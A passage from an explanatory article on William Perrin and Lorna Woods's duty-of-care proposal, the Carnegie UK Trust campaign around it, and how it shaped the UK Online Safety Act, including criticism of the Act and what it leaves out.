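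Woods and Perrin replied in April 2019 that the duty applied to systems, not to items of content. The regulator "must not be a censor" and would have to respect human rights law, under which any limit on expression must be lawful, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Companies could meet much of the duty without removing anything, through better complaints handling, age checks or tools that let users choose what they see. Networks could also keep different standards, so a site for football fans might tolerate language that a family service would not. *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care* (Woods and Perrin, 2021) restated the central point that a platform would not be liable for individual items.

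This is a good answer where the design of a service makes harm worse. A network that recommends posts does something close to choosing which conversations to broadcast to every carriage of a train. A railway doesn't do that, which weakens Smith's comparison between a network's responsibility for its users' words and a railway's for its passengers' conversations. His football case supports Woods and Perrin. The club did not throw the concrete, but it had failed to repair a feature of its ground that it knew people could use as a weapon, which is very like leaving the forwarding button unchanged after the first survey. Nor does it matter much that existing law stops at physical injury, since Woods and Perrin were asking Parliament for a new duty because the old ones did not reach far enough.

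The answer is weaker on lawful speech that upsets people. Woods and Perrin called their scheme content neutral, but nobody can measure emotional harm or misogyny on a network without first deciding which posts are examples of it. The regulator would therefore make that judgement in its template instead of post by post, and it would affect far more people. Deleting posts may also be the easiest way for a company to lower the figure in its next survey. The regulator could treat excessive removal as a failure, and Woods and Perrin did want companies to account for removing posts. But the duty they drafted mentioned only freedom from harm and did not require companies to protect lawful speech as well.

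Events in 2019 suggested that a duty about systems could easily become one about content. When the government published its white paper in April, Woods and Perrin praised it as "systems-based" in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). By December, Woods was objecting in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (2019) that the government's version focused too much on making companies take down posts after complaints, with a separate code for each type of content.

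## Carnegie UK and the campaign for the Online Safety Act

### The foundation's part

Perrin was not yet a trustee of the Carnegie UK Trust when the first post by Perrin and Woods appeared on its website in February 2018, though he had worked with its staff on local news. Carnegie UK Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts* for 2018 lists him as a trustee from May. It also calls him a trustee when describing the February launch, which could easily give the false impression that the trust had backed one of its own board members. He stayed on the board for eight years, and Carnegie UK (2026) announced on 15 July 2026 that he and four others had stepped down at the end of their terms.

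The foundation was well suited to a long campaign. Andrew Carnegie endowed it with $10 million in 1913, and by 2018 it had stopped taking unsolicited grant applications and ran its own projects with partners. Perrin told Samarthya-Howard that the endowment spared his team the daily competition for money and attention that most charities face. The trust also paid for some of Woods's time, so she could give free legal advice to charities that could not otherwise have afforded it.

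Perrin calls the campaign "highly federated", with separate groups working on child safety, fraud and racist abuse. Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, made sure that each group knew what the others were doing. She had spent more than 17 years in the civil service, according to Tech Policy Press' *Maeve Walsh*. Sometimes one group told another that they would be on opposing sides of a particular point, but they kept working together on the rest. Perrin thinks Carnegie could hold the groups together because it had no single cause of its own. He also says his team was accountable "in detail" to the trustees, of whom he was one.

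### Officials, Parliament and the press

Perrin says he reassured the civil servants responsible for technology with stories about dealing with Rupert Murdoch, casino operators and oil executives, and told them that global companies expect regulation and would not run away from it. He also kept talking to the technology companies, and after a bad meeting with officials his team would ring them to ask how they thought it had gone. These conversations were private, so his account is hard to check.

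From about 2016 the companies' executives appeared before parliamentary committees and, as Perrin remembers it, treated the members almost with ridicule. He believes the companies might have escaped regulation altogether if they had shown Parliament more respect. If he is right, the campaign owed a good deal to the anger that the companies themselves had provoked among parliamentarians.

His influence on Parliament is easier to trace. In March 2019 the Lords Communications Committee published *Regulating in a digital world*, which describes the Woods and Perrin proposal by name over several paragraphs, including the theme park comparison and the harm reduction cycle. The committee then recommended a duty of care enforced by Ofcom. In *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), a submission to MPs, Carnegie UK Trust wrote that this committee and the Commons Science and Technology Committee had both "endorsed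 the Carnegie model". That is a fair description of the Lords report, although the peers limited their duty to services where the public can openly upload and see content.

The press took the idea to a much larger audience. Perrin recalls writing about it for *The Observer* in the spring of 2018 and getting a call a couple of days later from *The Daily Telegraph*, which wanted to use it in a campaign on social media safety. Support from a right-wing paper was valuable under a Conservative government. But the right-wing press was divided, and Perrin remembers front pages about child protection alongside columns that called the plan a ridiculous restriction on free speech.

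According to the Carnegie UK Trust, those who had recommended a duty of care by April 2019 included the Children's Commissioner, the UK's chief medical officers, the NSPCC and the Labour Party, each in a slightly different form. The alliance later spread well beyond child safety. Perrin says fraudulent online advertising had become so common that it distorted the national crime figures, and Walsh helped bring in the financial services industry. Carnegie UK's *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* names the banking trade body UK Finance, the consumer group Which? and the Antisemitism Policy Trust as partners. Muslim groups and Black athletes who had suffered racist abuse also supported the campaign.

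Some campaigners for children disliked this expansion. Perrin still thinks a campaign about children alone would have done worse against the world's biggest companies, especially during the turmoil of the Johnson and Truss governments. The outcome of the fraud campaign supports his view. The government left paid advertising out of its draft bill in 2021, but the final Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to tackle fraudulent adverts.

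### The white paper

In May 2018 the government was still considering a voluntary code of practice, transparency reports and a levy on social media companies. Eleven months later the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told MPs that "the era of self-regulation of the internet must end" (Hansard, *Online Harms White Paper*, 2019). He announced a statutory duty of care with an independent regulator.

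The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) closely resembles Woods and Perrin's proposals, though neither its summary nor its chapter on the duty names them or the trust. Companies would have to do what was "reasonably practicable", a phrase Woods and Perrin had borrowed from health and safety law. The duty would also protect people who did not use a service, and the government gave the same example Woods and Perrin had used in January, a victim of intimate images shared without consent. The government even consulted on super-complaints from approved bodies. All these ideas existed elsewhere, but officials are unlikely to have arrived at the same combination independently.

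Wright has since confirmed the connection. On 3 November 2026 he gave evidence to the Lords inquiry recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He said he had faced a choice between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty of care, and that Woods and Perrin "persuaded me at the time that the duty-of-care approach was right". He called Perrin "probably the other intellectual godfather" of the approach. Wright was speaking seven years after the white paper and admitted to a sense of parental responsibility for the Act. But he was one of the two ministers who presented the white paper, and he had no obvious reason to credit others for its approach.

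The institutions involved have claimed more credit over time. On the day the white paper was published, the University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019) said only that the white paper "includes elements" of the pair's work. After the Act passed, the university's *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues* said that work had "resulted in the adoption" of the law. The earlier claim is too modest, given Wright's evidence, but the later one leaves out too many other people.

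One of them is Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights. Perrin says that in 2017 she had worked out, independently of Woods, how the design of a service creates harm. She put safety by design into data protection law before the online harms white paper appeared, and later played a large part in getting the Online Safety Bill passed. Perrin and Woods therefore have a strong claim to credit for the duty of care, but not for the whole idea of regulating design.

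The government also departed from their plan by including file hosting, private messaging and shops that publish customer reviews, and by giving the home secretary approval over the codes on terrorism and child abuse. Woods, Perrin and Walsh replied in June. According to the University of Essex's *Social Media Duty of Care team reply to government White Paper* (2019), they called the government's plan a "significant step" but asked for a better definition of the duty and objected that the government seemed to favour reacting to harm over designing services to prevent it.

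### From white paper to Act

In December 2019 the team published its own bill to show how Parliament could create the duty. The next month Lord McNally, with Carnegie's support, introduced a short bill that never became law. It would have required Ofcom to report on online risks, so that preparation could start before the main legislation. In February 2020 the government confirmed that it would go ahead with a duty of care and wanted Ofcom to enforce it, a decision the Carnegie UK Trust (2020) said "mirrors" its team's thinking. When the government published a draft bill in 2021, the team produced a revised version with notes explaining each significant change.

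The Queen appointed Perrin an OBE during this work. The official honours list, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2020), is dated 10 October 2020 and cites his "services to Technology and Internet Safety Policy". Carnegie UK's chronology wrongly puts the award in September. Woods received an OBE in the same list for "services to Internet Safety Policy". Carnegie UK's profile of Perrin attributes his OBE to his work with Woods, which was probably the main reason, though his official citation is slightly broader. The honour is good evidence that the government valued his work, though only weak evidence of how much he changed the law.

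On 26 May 2022 Perrin gave evidence to the MPs examining the bill. According to Hansard, he complained that the government had not said which harms to adults and children would count as priorities. He said this left companies and victims uncertain and made the bill "rather hard to scrutinise", and he suggested listing the harms in new schedules. At the same hearing Woods asked for a single overall risk assessment, because the bill required a separate one for each type of content, which she thought made companies prejudge what they would find.

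Perrin got part of what he wanted. The Act lists the main kinds of content that services must protect children from, but the government dropped the duties on content that is lawful but harmful to adults in late 2022.

The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Carnegie UK (2023) said that day that the duty of care "remains at the core" of it. The Act does keep the general approach, since it requires companies to assess risks and run systems to reduce them under Ofcom's supervision. But Parliament created separate duties, mainly on illegal content and content harmful to children, rather than the general duty to prevent foreseeable harm that Woods and Perrin had proposed. Perrin marked Royal Assent by praising Woods's "innovative thinking" and a coalition of more than 50 organisations.

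### What Perrin thinks is missing

Perrin gave his fullest assessment of the Act to Samarthya-Howard in October 2024, before its main duties took effect. He was surprised to have won a provision on animal cruelty, which hardly anyone had campaigned for. But he had lost several things he considered much more important.

Perrin said the government had "largely cut out" the protection of adults from racist and religious abuse. The campaign also fell short of its goals on the abuse of women. He blamed libertarians in the governing party. The Act does give adults some protection. Since March 2025 services have had to reduce the risk of illegal content, including racially or religiously aggravated public order offences (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing). The rules on harmful but lawful content protect only under-18s.

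In place of the adult duties, Parliament required the largest platforms, known as Category 1 services, to offer adults tools for filtering out some kinds of abuse and self-harm material. In February 2026 the Free Speech Union (2026), a campaign group, reported that Ofcom had yet to decide which platforms belonged in Category 1. The delay held up the filtering tools. It also held up the Act's protections for journalism, which was why the union objected.

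Perrin called the outcome on suicide "perverse" because British broadcasters follow careful rules on the subject, but he could not get similar protection for adults on social media. His complaint is about lawful material. Encouraging someone to kill themselves is a crime, so services must act against it whatever the user's age. They must also keep children away from content that promotes suicide.

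Perrin was especially angry about a small website in Texas that, he said, helps people to kill themselves. The campaign had won a vote in Parliament meant to bring small, dangerous sites under the stricter duties, but Ofcom was not keen to apply those duties to them. Perrin wanted the duties to depend on risk alone. He said that such sites appeared to have been "left off", which somewhat overstated the gap, since the illegal content duties apply to services of every size. In April 2025 Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act, into a suicide forum.

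The Act can burden small sites even when they are harmless. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites a government estimate that the law would cover 25,000 British providers, 80 per cent of them with fewer than ten employees. In a Commons debate in December 2025, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 Repeal*, an MP described a football forum whose administrator had nearly closed it when the Act came into force. Ofcom had published thousands of pages of guidance, which volunteers struggle to read. Perrin's risk test would in principle leave such a forum with little to do, but somebody would still have to read enough of the guidance to establish that.

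In 2024 Perrin said the Act mentioned safety by design too weakly, and that Ofcom had taken this to mean it need not concentrate on the idea. Later evidence supports him. Two years later Woods told the Lords inquiry much the same, saying that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically requires. In Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2025), Lord Clement-Jones contrasted the children's codes with Parliament's ambition for the Act. A coalition of children's groups defended the Act in 5Rights Foundation's *Protecting Childhood Online* (2025) but wanted further action on "risky and harmful design practices".

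The early results are disappointing. Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. Wright suggested that the harms might be multiplying as fast as the regulator dealt with them, and Woods said enforcement had only just begun. Both still thought the Act's basic approach was right. In evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom told the inquiry that it had to consult, gather evidence and take account of human rights law before acting. These points reasonably explain the slow progress, but not why the codes give so little weight to design.

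Perrin also failed to get special protection for elections, which he called "absolutely vital". In 2019 the Carnegie UK Trust and six other organisations had asked the government to do more about harm to democracy. Under Perrin's proposal, a company would treat an election as a foreseeable risk. It would interview candidates about the abuse they had received, assess the danger and agree a plan under the regulator's supervision. The plan might include tools for blocking abuse or a rapid-response helpline. He said in 2024 that he was still campaigning for this. The Act contains no such duty. However, a parliamentary committee concerned with the security of MPs and elections questioned Ofcom in 2025 about how far the law would change platforms' behaviour, according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

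### The free speech case

Perrin has little patience with people who put free speech ahead of protecting children. He told Samarthya-Howard that this was a failure to balance rights and "quite repugnant", because most legal systems put the right to life first. His argument is good when applied to a forum that helps people to kill themselves, but much weaker for offensive posts between adults, where a life is seldom at stake and a company worried about fines has a reason to delete too much.

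Critics say the existing duties already go too far. Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing* (2025) supports "sensible measures" to protect children but argues that the Act is damaging privacy, cybersecurity and free expression. Smith, who earlier objected that a duty suited to physical injury does not suit speech, now doubts that amendments can repair the Act. He argues that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that users need the same certainty because companies restrict users' speech to comply. A broad duty is flexible but vague, so the regulator has to fill in the detail, which takes years. He expects governments to keep alternating between flexible duties and detailed rules. Restoring the adult duties that Perrin wanted would make this problem worse, unless Parliament defined the harms much more precisely than the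 2018 proposal did.

The government now plans to ban under-16s from social media from spring 2027. Collings and York, whose criticism appears in Techdirt's *online safety act*, object that users of all ages will have to prove their age and that teenagers will lose educational videos and local events along with the harmful material. This fixed rule also departs from the duty of care, since it keeps children off a service without changing its design. In a Lords debate on TheyWorkForYou, a peer thanked the government for a binding commitment to impose some form of age or functionality restrictions on under-16s, focused partly on addictive features. Restricting such features would be closer to what Perrin and Kidron wanted.

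### Since the Act

According to Perrin's undated profile at the Family Online Safety Institute, he founded the Online Harms Network and chaired a large group of civil society organisations for several years. The profile gives no details of the network's work. The Online Safety Act Network, which Walsh directs and Woods advises, is a separate body. It supports more than 80 organisations and people working on how Ofcom applies the Act, and has taken over much of the coordination that Walsh used to do at Carnegie.

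Perrin has also been a trustee of other charities, including the Good Things Foundation, the Indigo Trust and 360Giving, according to the 2020 honours list. He was still at the Indigo Trust in October 2024. He does not appear to have said anything substantial in public about regulating AI, and the subject did not come up in his 2024 interview.

The duty of care has spread abroad. Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2026 that requires online services to take measures to keep users safe (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Perrin says Carnegie UK had worked in Australia, and Walsh's Online Safety Act Network cited his and Woods's 2018 proposal in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*. Australian officials therefore had access to the proposal, but this does not show how much it influenced them. The International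 Institute of Communications says the model "may have inspired" parts of the EU's Digital Services Act.
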